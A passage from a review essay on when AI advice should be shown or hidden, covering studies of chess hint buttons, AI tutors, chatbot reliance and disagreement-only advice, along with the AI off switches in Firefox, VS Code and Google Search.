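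Accounts of the study conflict on how much help each group got. PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* describes two groups that had the same overall amount of help and differed only in when they could get it. But according to the researchers' project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, one group could get more help than the other. In both groups, players automatically got a message when a position contained an especially good move, but the message didn't reveal the move. After they moved, the software either confirmed their choice or showed and explained the move they had missed. One group, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

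After 12 weeks, the players without the button had improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. One of the researchers explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with the button did better during training games but much worse in tests without AI. Those without it eventually caught up even in the training games. The business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap in learning remained in follow-up tests weeks after the training ended.

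Players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, when they were asking every three to four moves. That implies games of about 40 moves and a starting rate of roughly one request every eight moves. Rising use of the AI Consult button in Nairobi looked like a success because more clinicians were getting advice that was usually right. But a rising request rate alone doesn't show whether people are learning to use a tool or giving up on doing the work themselves.

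The players knew what was happening. One told the researchers that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on". When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button picked "no tips", the most popular answer.

### Why an extra option did harm

Poulidis and colleagues give two reasons why the help button hurt players even though they could ignore it whenever it would do harm. Players with the button struggled less with difficult positions, and they played 24% fewer training games. Many said the button made training feel less rewarding.

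Playing fewer games can't easily explain the whole gap. If players learned equally from every game, playing 24% fewer would have cut the 64% improvement to about 49%. The remaining 19 percentage points of the gap would have to come from learning less in each game.

The researchers trace the loss to requests for help with positions that were challenging but within the player's reach. Help with very easy or far too difficult positions made little difference. This makes sense, since players learn little from positions they would have solved at once or never. But players chose when to press the button, so this part of the analysis has the same selection problem as the comparison between opened and unopened verdicts in face matching.

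Beginners and advanced players both asked for help too often. Riedl and Bogert found that stronger players on Lichess sought feedback more often, but they were studying finished games, which is different from resisting the answer during one. More motivated players, judged by the hours per week they had spent on chess before the study, lost less from having the button, but even the most motivated learned less with it than without it.

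Some players may have been trying to climb the platform's leaderboard rather than failing to control themselves. The leaderboard ranked players on engagement and performance, so if revealed moves improved their rank, pressing the button was a reasonable choice, even though it was a poor way to learn chess.

### What the chess result is evidence for

The study compared players who got hints with players who got hints plus full answers on request, so the groups differed in both access to answers and control over the timing of help. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw just as many best moves, but at moments the players didn't choose. If that group had also learned little, the cause would be the answers rather than the players' control over when they saw them.

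No group in the study saw the best move at every turn, so the study does not support always showing advice over showing it on request. Even in the last week, players with the button chose about seven moves in ten without asking for the answer. Someone who always saw the best move would have had far less reason to think. If a designer has already decided to provide answers, a button may well be better for users' skill than always showing them.

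The button also slowed learning without reversing it. According to Glessmer, players in both groups improved more than club members who hadn't used the platform, although people who join a 12-week training programme may be keener to begin with. The usual word for this worry, "deskilling", suggests that people lose an ability, but these players gained less than they could have.

### A tutor that opened after ten minutes

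In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found signs that locking help for a while reduces learning. They had predicted that it would improve learning by preventing people from asking for help too early. In a Berlin laboratory, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study an economics text for a multiple-choice test that paid €0.25 per right answer. Some only read the text, while others could also question an AI tutor, either from the start or after the first ten minutes. Nobody had the text or the tutor during the test.

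Students with the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who only read, or about 9% more. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than those who only read, which could easily be due to chance. The abstract calls the difference between the two tutor groups significant, but the p-value was 0.066. This is weak evidence that locking the tutor at first did harm, and some evidence against a large benefit.

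Students with free access to the tutor read for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question, and asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor opened. Fischer and colleagues suggest that confusion had built up while these students read alone, and that an early answer would have helped them follow the rest of the text.

The chess button gave players what they were supposed to work out themselves. The tutor could explain the text, but students still had to answer the test questions on their own, so asking it wasn't much of a shortcut. The students also had a paid test within half an hour, while the chess players had 12 weeks in which their self-control could weaken, and their requests for help rose gradually over that time. A tutor like the one in Berlin might have worse results over a whole term.

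Self-control may have mattered in Berlin too. The tutor clearly helped students who said they seldom put off important learning tasks, but not those who said they often did. Fischer and colleagues call these comparisons only suggestive, because the groups were small and they made several of them.

Students were also poor judges of when to ask. Those who had no tutor thought it was best to read for about 17 minutes before asking, but the students who did best asked after about six. People who hold back from AI out of a sense of discipline can therefore be wrong to do so, although the chess players were right that their button was bad for them.

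### When the chatbot disappears

Much shorter exposure to answers can also affect later work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. Some participants had a GPT-5 chatbot beside a series of fraction or reading problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The chatbot was then removed without warning, and participants had to do three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and the researchers used the skip rate to measure persistence.

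| Final three problems, no AI | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could meet that threshold by copying from the chatbot. This excluded 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it. In the second trial, they screened people with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance, so the evidence that people did worse is stronger than the evidence that they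 gave up more.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a great deal. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarifications and 77% for people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about fractions.

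Participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, and the researchers told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a fraction problem is weak evidence of lost character. The group without AI had also just practised on all the earlier problems, so some of the gap reflects practice the AI group missed, as in chess. The trials don't show how long the effect lasts. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, an earlier chat made no clear difference to later answers.

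Studies of ordinary schoolwork cover much longer periods but are weaker evidence of cause and effect. The Decoder reports on 26,000 students whose homework scores rose by 18% in the six months after they first used AI, while their scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The students themselves reported when they had started using AI, and the analysis assumes that users and non-users would otherwise have developed alike. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from ten years of data that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built.

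### People who want the work done

If only today's output counts, asking for the answer can be the right choice. A passport clerk isn't there to get better at matching faces, and most people who use a calculator don't regret losing their skill at long division. The chess players who pressed the help button played better chess at the time.

The usual reply is that professionals need skill to catch the AI's mistakes, and some evidence suggests that AI help can weaken that skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who had AI assistance ended up weaker at reading and debugging code, although some ways of using it preserved learning. The education journalist Barshay recounts a similar problem in aviation, where overreliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend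 that pilots use it less, so that they would still know how to fly when it failed.

The strength of this reply depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the face-matching experiment, people judged about 70% of pairs correctly when the AI's verdict on screen was wrong. If the software is wrong on 75 pairs in 1,000, people with that accuracy would make about 23 errors on those pairs. If lack of practice lowered their accuracy to 50%, they would make about 38, which is 15 more per 1,000 pairs. If the software were wrong on only one pair in 1,000, the same loss of skill would add one error per 5,000 pairs.

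When an AI tool is very accurate, the better reasons to protect human skill are software outages and sudden changes in the work that make the tool less accurate. Its routine mistakes are a poor reason. Workplaces also need new experts, and INSEAD Knowledge warns that junior staff who regularly accept AI solutions to difficult cases may never develop the reasoning they need when the AI fails.

Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people who rarely work alone never find out what they can do. If they are right, a clerk who often presses the button for advice will also get worse at deciding when to press it. Deciding without looking at the AI's verdict won't necessarily fix this, because the clerk may never learn that two faces belonged to different people. The chess players, by contrast, learned after an alert whether they had missed the best move.

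### Delays, prices and locks

Hamsa Bastani, one of the chess researchers, suggests a 30-second wait before each hint or a limit on requests per session. The chess study tested neither. Buçinca and colleagues tested a 30-second wait in the meal experiment, but they measured overreliance, not learning. The Berlin experiment tested a single long delay, with disappointing results.

Wu and colleagues instead tested a points penalty for using help. They gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in order, with one point for each solved puzzle. During the middle part of the session, two of the three groups could reveal an object's position, losing 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other. People made an average of 6.7 requests with the lower penalty and 3.3 with the higher one. Later, with no help available, everyone had become faster, but the improvement was largest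 for the group that never had help (1.95 more correct objects per minute), smaller with the higher penalty (1.66) and smallest with the lower one (1.32). We would expect this order if easily obtained help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the lower-penalty group and the group without help passed only a lenient statistical test, and 33 of the 82 people who could request help never did.

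The share of time people spent working before they first asked for help predicted how much they learned, while the number of requests didn't. Although this is only a correlation, it suggests that designers should worry less about how often people ask than about whether they try on their own first.

Several researchers have tied AI help to the user's effort. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote about the four-day week with different kinds of access to AI.

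For one group, the chatbot offered only coaching until the draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument. After that, it would also write text on request. For another group, the option to request text unlocked at a time copied from someone in the first group, regardless of what the writer had done so far. Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages without AI help.

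The writers who had to earn access were about as accurate at spotting flawed passages as those with the timer, but they finished faster and were better at classifying the errors. This suggests that effort has benefits that waiting alone doesn't. However, Su and colleagues recruited the timer group later instead of assigning people to it at random. The study also took about an hour, so it can't show whether people would still put in the effort after three months.

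Changing the kind of help the button gives may work better than changing when it is available. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), cited by Fischer and colleagues, reports a school maths experiment in which practising with ordinary GPT-4 harmed later exam results. The harm disappeared when the researchers instructed the model to encourage students to think instead of giving them answers, although Liu and colleagues describe it as only partly reduced. But students may not bother with this kind of help. Chalkbeat quotes a recent research summary that found that "when given AI tutors, many students do not engage".

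Delays could make that worse. In an exploratory analysis of 1,137 maths sessions, *StudentBench* (2026) links faster replies from AI tutors to more engagement, more correct practice and larger gains. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that long waits made chatbot users less likely to keep asking. A delay may therefore discourage people from asking useful questions as well as lazy ones.

People can also set their own limits on AI use, but they find them hard to keep. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students described feeling powerless to stop using AI even though they thought it harmed their learning. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026) describes programming students who wrote their own rules for using AI. The rules helped most of them make better decisions, but some students abandoned rules they valued because an easier option was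 always available.

The 40% of chess players who would have chosen "no tips" may have wanted a limit they couldn't undo mid-game. A switch that locks for the whole session would let them decide before they reach a difficult position. A case-by-case switch can be better for accuracy, but its flexibility makes self-control harder. None of these experiments tested a locking switch, so it is only a guess that people would choose one, or learn more if they did.

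## Can another rule choose better than the user when to show advice?

How well a request button works depends on how well users judge when they need advice, and tired or overconfident people often judge badly. Designers can instead use a rule to decide when advice appears. Some rules simply make everyone answer first, while others use a record of each person's past mistakes. Most of the experiments below compare a rule with always-shown advice or with no help, not with a button, so they give only indirect evidence on whether a rule chooses better than the user.

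### Answer first, then see the advice

The simplest rule is the "update" design from the meal experiment, in which people answer first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. Since everyone sees the advice, the rule helps only if forming a view first makes people better at judging the advice.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. An AI's predictions were right for 11 of the students. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest had to answer before seeing it. Nobody learned during the task which answers were right.

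People who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of ending up in agreement with the AI when it was wrong (p = 0.001). They also took longer to complete the whole study (16.4 minutes, compared with 13.8). The rule had no overall effect on trust, which was only weakly correlated with how often people agreed with the AI (0.25).

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case became more open to another opinion. The AI may also have sometimes confirmed a mistake. First answers were right only 67% of the time, so a wrong prediction must sometimes have matched the user's own wrong answer and made it seem correct. However, the stakes were imaginary, and everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend on something peculiar to those four students.

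In a trial with doctors, the order made less difference. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases based on real patients, along with a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical reference sites, scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's advice and revising.

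The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). But the AI alone averaged 87%, so any design that made doctors follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. With a weaker AI, the same design might have lowered them.

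The trial also revealed a problem with asking a language model for a second opinion. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in 48% of a sample of these cases, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. When the model wasn't given a doctor's answers, this happened in only 3% of cases. A model that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is unlikely to catch mistakes in them, so the obvious remedy is to have it analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answers. Face-matching software avoids the problem because it works only from the photographs.

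### Advice only on disagreement

If the user has already answered, showing advice that agrees may be of little use. A system can therefore show advice only when it disagrees with the user's answer, much as AI Consult showed red and yellow signals only for visits where the model detected a possible problem.

Kokje and colleagues tested this rule in their Experiment 2. Eighty-six people each judged 40 pairs of faces without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict always shown and 40 with the verdict shown only when it disagreed with their own. Under the disagreement rule, participants first answered "match" or "mismatch". If the AI's verdict was the same, they moved on to the next pair. If it differed, they saw it and answered again. They knew how the rule worked and that the AI could be wrong.

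Accuracy was 93.2% with the disagreement rule and 92.3% with always-shown advice, not a significant difference. The AI alone was right 92.5% of the time. Across the three experiments, including the two with on-request information, the disagreement rule was the first design with which people did better than the AI on average. But their lead over the AI was only about 23 decisions out of 3,440, so it could be luck.

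The table converts the paper's percentages into errors per 1,000 pairs.

| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Always shown | Only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict on screen | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no verdict | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The third row shows where the rule fails. If the clerk and the software both mistake two strangers for the same person, they don't disagree, so the clerk gets no warning. A clerk who knows the rule may even take the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer was right. Under the rule, people relied too much on displayed advice in only 0.9% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when advice was always shown. But in another 1.9%, they made the same error as the software without seeing its advice, so they agreed with a wrong verdict in 2.8% of decisions in total.

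Kokje and colleagues attribute the worse results on the AI's mistakes to this blind spot, but it can't be the whole explanation, because always showing these people the verdict would also have confirmed their mistake. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, people's unaided first answers were wrong 26% of the time. People who always saw the AI's verdict were wrong on 28% of such pairs, so the verdict seems to have misled few of them. With the disagreement rule, the error rate rose from 26% to 38%, because some people who had started with the right answer changed it after seeing that the AI disagreed.

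Much of the apparent fall in overreliance from 2.1% to 0.9% comes from how the researchers counted. The first figure includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway, and the second excludes them. These rates are uncertain because each person saw only three wrong verdicts per design, but the difference is in the same direction as in the student-support experiment.

The rule still came out slightly ahead because it helped when the AI was right, which was most of the time. For every 1,000 pairs, the software correctly contradicted about 98 first answers, and people corrected 58 of them. The rule also interrupted people on only about 15% of pairs. But the AI was wrong in 36% of those interruptions, because its mistakes tend to occur in disagreements. A clerk who knows only that the software is 92.5% accurate could easily defer to it too often. Knowing that it is right in about 64%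 of disagreements would be more useful.

### Learning where each user needs help

A clerk who is good with clear photographs and bad with blurred ones would benefit from a rule that knows this. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that tries to learn such a rule for each user while they work. The more successful of its two versions follows these steps:

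1. When a new case arrives, it finds the most similar cases that the user has already done.
2. For each form of support, including none, it calculates how often the user made mistakes on those cases.
3. It picks the form with the lowest estimated error, but makes some allowance for forms it has rarely tried, so that it keeps learning.
4. After the user answers, it records whether the answer was right and updates its estimates.

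Suppose a clerk has got 6 of 20 blurred pairs wrong working alone and 2 of 20 with the software's verdict. On clear pairs, the clerk has got 1 of 50 wrong alone and 3 of 50 with the verdict. Modiste would tend to show the verdict on the next blurred pair and hide it on clear ones, even if the clerk hadn't noticed the pattern.

In the first of two experiments, 30 people labelled 100 pictures of animals. The researchers had degraded some of the pictures so that people could label birds unaided but needed a model's prediction for deer and cats, and other people's labels for horses and frogs. By the last ten pictures, people using this version of Modiste made fewer errors than those given any fixed form of support or a policy based on what had worked for other people. This shows that the method can find a pattern that the researchers had built in, although each arrangement had only five participants.

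In the second, less artificial experiment, fifty people answered 60 quiz questions on computer science, US foreign policy, biology and mathematics, some with the help of an early language model. Modiste led to better results than no help, but on average no better than always showing the model's answer. Most people did better with the model, so a selective rule had little to add, and it would have even less to add with a stronger model. Modiste did often hide the model's answers on mathematics, the model's weak subject, especially from people who were good at mathematics.

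Modiste also needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right. Participants got this after every question, but a passport clerk may never find out that an impostor got through. An employer could mix in test pairs with known answers, though a rule trained on those might not suit real travellers.

### Adapting the help to trust

People's reliance also changes as they see the AI succeed or fail, so a rule that learns from their past behaviour can become out of date. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, make this criticism of Modiste and propose using the person's current trust instead. In their study, members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed fictional patients. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their own. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

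Trust predicted whether people accepted the AI's advice on the next question. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The rule added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason report that these explanations reduced inappropriate reliance at these moments by up to 38%. Showing the same kind of explanation every time was less useful, and sometimes harmful. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message claiming that the AI was "thinking" didn't help people whose trust was low.

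They also tried the rule with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people per group.

| Cases where the user and the AI first disagreed | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right final decision, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Rejected right advice, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These comparisons may overstate the rule's benefit. Explanations can change trust, so the people who reported low or high trust in one group may have differed from those who did so in the other. In the experiments on reasons against the AI's answer, the gains were smaller when the researchers looked at all disagreements. Everyone saw the AI's answer and the rule changed only the supporting information, so the results don't show that hiding advice from trusting users would work.

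The thresholds are another weakness, because high trust isn't necessarily a mistake. The simulated AIs were right 71% or 64% of the time, so trust of 9 out of 10 was often too high. The same trust would be reasonable for face-matching software that is right 99% of the time, and giving users reasons to doubt its verdicts could do more harm than good. Asking for a rating after every case would also slow the work down. The researchers tried to estimate trust from behaviour instead, but their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings.

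### Marking the moment without giving the answer

A system can also tell people when to be careful without telling them what to do. In the three-month chess study, both groups got such alerts. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested the alerts themselves in another experiment, which they describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* About 300 players from 55 countries played full games. In some games, the software revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked such moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

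Revealing the move improved the immediate choice more than an alert did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. One said they "got lazy" and stopped calculating. Alerts improved both the immediate choice and later moves. For expert players, the alert alone gave more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move. Weaker players gained less from it, presumably because they were less able to find a good move after being told there was one.

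The researchers blame the later mistakes on reduced effort and a broken train of thought. A strong move may also lead to a position the player doesn't understand. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) deals with this by recommending the move that gives a human player, rather than a chess program, the best prospects. A model trained on many human games also chooses when to give advice. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, this helped players of low and medium skill.

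Alerts suit optional advice well because they contain no verdict for people to anchor on, and they could prompt someone to press a request button they would otherwise forget. But few systems can identify critical moments as well as a chess program can. Face-matching software could flag pairs with a similarity score close to its cut-off, but these pairs are hard for the software and may not be the ones the clerk finds hard. The software would also raise no alert when it was wrong about a pair whose score was far from the cut-off.

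### Who has authority, and who has the data?

The more closely a rule fits the user, the more it has to know about them.

| Rule | What the system needs to know |
|---|---|
| Answer first | Only that the user has answered |
| Advice on disagreement | The user's answer to each case |
| Modiste | Each answer, and soon afterwards whether it was right |
| Help adapted to trust | The user's trust, case by case |
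| Alerts without answers | Which moments are critical |

Managers may want to use a record of a clerk's mistakes to judge the clerk's performance. If clerks expect that, they may answer defensively or copy the software, which would spoil the data that the rule depends on.

A rule for when to show advice also has to account for when the AI is likely to be wrong. In an interview about a study of chest X-rays, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that when the AI was uncertain, people who saw its output were less accurate than people who had no AI. Hiding uncertain advice could therefore help, but only if the AI's uncertainty reliably predicts its mistakes. A doctor who sees no advice may also conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

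Another reasonable objection is that a professional who answers for a decision should choose what information to use. This objection is weak against the disagreement rule, because users still learn the software's answer: it either contradicts them or stays silent, which means it agrees. The objection is much stronger against a rule like Modiste's, which can withhold a relevant answer because of a statistical pattern the user can't see. If the clerk lets an impostor through while the software's correct verdict is hidden, it seems unfair to blame the clerk.

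Still, users' own choices can also fail for reasons they can't see. In the Dutch trial of cholesterol advice, doctors alone decided when to ask for it, and many patients didn't get the screening they needed. A sensible compromise would be to let a rule decide what advice appears by default and give users a button to show the rest. Users could then see all the advice without having to know when they needed it. None of these experiments tested that combination.

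### Letting the user set the limits

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) presents another way for users to share control with the system. Its assistant, SpotMe, helps people explore data on a website. Every 15 seconds, SpotMe reviews the last 30 seconds of screen activity, speech, and mouse and keyboard use, then stays silent, asks whether the user wants help or gives help directly.

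SpotMe chooses when to help, but within limits the user sets. Users can turn off its access to the screen, speech, or mouse and keyboard. Separately, they can make it stay silent or ask first, and they can switch off particular kinds of help, such as interpreting the data.

Sixteen people tried SpotMe on a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. At the end, seven chose to allow direct help, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent, and three said it would depend on the situation. Nine people left all three channels on, but four of those nine still limited SpotMe to asking first or staying silent. A single "how proactive" slider couldn't have given those four what they wanted. An assistant that watches silently is a form of on-request advice, and the user doesn't have to explain the problem when asking. However, it has to monitor the user continuously,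 and one participant worried about private conversations while the dashboard was open.

SpotMe also logs the moments when it considered helping but didn't, with the reasons. Before seeing the log, some participants had mistaken the lack of help for a delay. All 16 said the log helped them understand how SpotMe worked, although several disagreed with individual decisions. A similar log might help with the disagreement rule, since a screen with no advice could mean either that the software agrees or that it has stopped working.

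Khan and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these settings improved people's conclusions. Participants also chose their settings after a single session of about 90 minutes on a researcher's computer, and might choose differently after a month. One of the two who preferred silence still wanted SpotMe to step in if they were "completely misinterpreting the data". That is reasonable, but the assistant would have to recognise a serious mistake when the user can't, and be right often enough that the user doesn't switch it off.

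## What can users switch off in real products, and what happens when advice is hidden?

SpotMe let users set detailed limits on its help, but only 16 people tried it. Far more people use browsers, code editors and search engines with built-in AI, and these products vary widely in what users can turn off. Much of this AI does small tasks rather than advising on decisions, so how people use its switches is only a rough guide to how a clerk or doctor would use a switch for AI advice.

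### One switch for a whole browser

Mozilla's Firefox browser has one of the broadest switches. According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, turning on "Block AI enhancements" hides current and future AI features and stops pop-ups that promote them. The features include suggestions for grouping tabs, a chatbot in the sidebar and a short list of key points from a page the user is thinking of opening.

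Firefox's AI features are available unless the user blocks them, and users can set each one separately. In Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox*, "Available" means that the user can see and use a feature, "Enabled" that they have opted in to it, and "Blocked" that it is hidden and unusable. A user can therefore block everything and then bring back only translation. Mozilla promises in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that these choices will survive updates. It still described the switch the same way in a September 2026 post that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog.

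Several of these features already appear only on request, such as the key points, which users see when they click and hold a link. Switching off such a feature removes the option to ask for help, which is a bigger step than hiding a verdict that would otherwise be on screen. The switch also covers only Firefox's own features, so websites can still show their own AI summaries.

### Settings for programmers

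Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a similar master setting called "chat.disableAIFeatures". According to the editor's *AI settings reference*, it hides and disables built-in AI features, such as chat and suggestions that appear as the programmer types, and disables the extensions for Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The setting is off by default, so the AI features are on.

Visual Studio Code's setting for turning off AI stays as the programmer left it, like the editor's other settings. Firefox's switch is meant to cover new AI features too, but this setting may miss some. bpasero, a member of the Visual Studio Code team, wrote in an online discussion that a new AI feature may occasionally ignore the setting, and that the team tries to fix such cases quickly. A programmer who turned AI off may then have to turn off the new feature separately.

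The editor also has narrower settings, some of which resemble the designs that researchers have compared. One controls when the editor searches a project by meaning instead of by exact words. It can do so only when the programmer asks (the default), only when an ordinary search finds nothing, or every time. These options match on-request, triggered and always-shown advice. The editor can also suggest the programmer's next edit. By default it shows this suggestion unasked, but the programmer can keep it collapsed until they press a key or hover over a marker.

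Programmers can also turn suggestions on or off for each programming language. By default, Copilot's suggestions are on for most languages but off in plain-text files. A switch like this covers more than a single case but less than the whole product. It lets people turn off suggestions where they know the tool is weak, without having to decide again every few seconds. A similar switch for a clerk might hide the verdict for card photographs more than ten years old, if the software did badly with those.

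Users may not be able to change some of these settings themselves. For example, an employer can manage the setting for next-edit suggestions, and a programmer would then have to ask an administrator to change it.

Zed (2025), the maker of another code editor, heard from people who couldn't use AI or preferred not to, and added a setting that disables all the editor's AI. It also planned to offer the switch to new users during setup. That would make the choice hard to miss, whereas the people who find a setting deep in a menu are mostly those who already want to change something.

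### Google Search has no off switch

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that usually appear above the ordinary search results. They are a form of triggered advice, since they appear only when Google's systems determine that they would be especially helpful. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google calls them a core feature of its search engine and says users can't turn them off. It suggests selecting the "Web" filter after searching to see only text links.

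By the time a searcher applies the filter, the summary has often already appeared, and they may have read it. The filter also applies only to that search, so a summary may appear again on the next one.

People have found other ways to avoid the summaries. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) describes two of those listed in the table, and 9to5Google describes the browser extension.

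| Method | How long it lasts | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Select the Web filter | One search | The summary may appear first |
| Add "-ai" to the search | One search | Fails if the search is about AI |
| Make the Web filter Chrome's default | Until the user changes it | Also removes top news stories and Wikipedia summaries |
| Install an extension that hides AI Overviews | While it is installed | Depends on an outside developer |

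The third method requires pasting a line of code into Chrome's settings. Corbett found that it also stopped her from using the search bar as a calculator. Someone who only wants to avoid AI summaries therefore has to give up unrelated features.

Google had not added a switch for hiding AI Overviews by late 2026. Jonniaux (2026) reports in *Google impose ses Aperçus IA en France* that they reached France on 22 July without an official button to hide them. Google was also introducing an opt-out from its AI search features, but Southern (2026) explains in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that it is for website owners, not people searching.

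Schools have also wanted a switch. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026), a critical opinion piece, cites a *New York Times* report that Google was threatening to withdraw schools' access to its search engine if they banned its AI. Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less" and that its AI would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers. Later that month, *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that Los Angeles schools had blocked AI Overviews with another company's filter. Students there have no more choice than before, because the district decides for them.

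### How many people use an off switch?

Companies rarely publish figures on how many users switch AI off, but Mozilla's chief executive has given some. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) recalls that a backlash after he spoke about bringing AI into Firefox led Mozilla to hurry out controls for turning it off. In the months after their launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. People were more likely to block features that felt like generative AI than ones such as translation.

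The other 96% or so were not necessarily happy with the AI. Some probably never found the switch, some never noticed the AI, and people who strongly disliked it may have left for another browser. Others may have liked knowing that they could turn it off. Enzor-DeMeo gives no figures on trust, so we can't tell whether the switch made people trust Firefox more.

The figures do show that a switch can have little overall effect if few people use it. Suppose that hiding a tool's advice made people 10 percentage points more accurate, a very large benefit. If 1% of users hid it and the rest kept the default setting, average accuracy across all users would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

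People turn advice off much more often when it bothers them. Many cars warn drivers who drift out of their lane, usually with a beep or a vibration, and let them switch the warning off. Reagan and McCartt (2016), in *Observed activation status of lane departure warning and forward collision warning of Honda vehicles at dealership service centers*, checked cars that owners had brought in for servicing. Only about a third had the lane warning switched on, while all but one had the warning of a collision ahead switched on.

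*Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018), which covered several manufacturers, found a smaller gap. Systems for staying in lane were on in 51% of the cars that had them, compared with 93% for systems that prevent frontal crashes, even though the drivers and cars were similar.

Annoyance is the most likely reason drivers switch off lane warnings more often than collision warnings. A driver can set off a lane warning many times on an ordinary trip, for instance by changing lanes without signalling, and usually knows about the drift already. Collision warnings are rarer and more alarming. The 2018 study also found lane systems on more often when they vibrated than when they beeped, so making the advice less irritating may keep more people using it. But checking the switch in a service bay doesn't show who set it or why, or whether the driver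 was any less safe without the warning.

Most advisory tools are more like the lane warnings than Firefox, because they interrupt people unasked. Doctors in the Montreal prescribing trial also changed the alert settings more often when alerts appeared automatically. Heavy use of an off switch may therefore mean that the advice needs fixing. Little use is harder to interpret, because the advice may be good or people may be unable to find the switch.

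### Hiding AI Overviews for two weeks

Google doesn't offer a switch, but two economists built one and controlled it themselves for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Participants installed an extension that recorded their desktop browsing for two weeks and could change Google's results page before they saw it.

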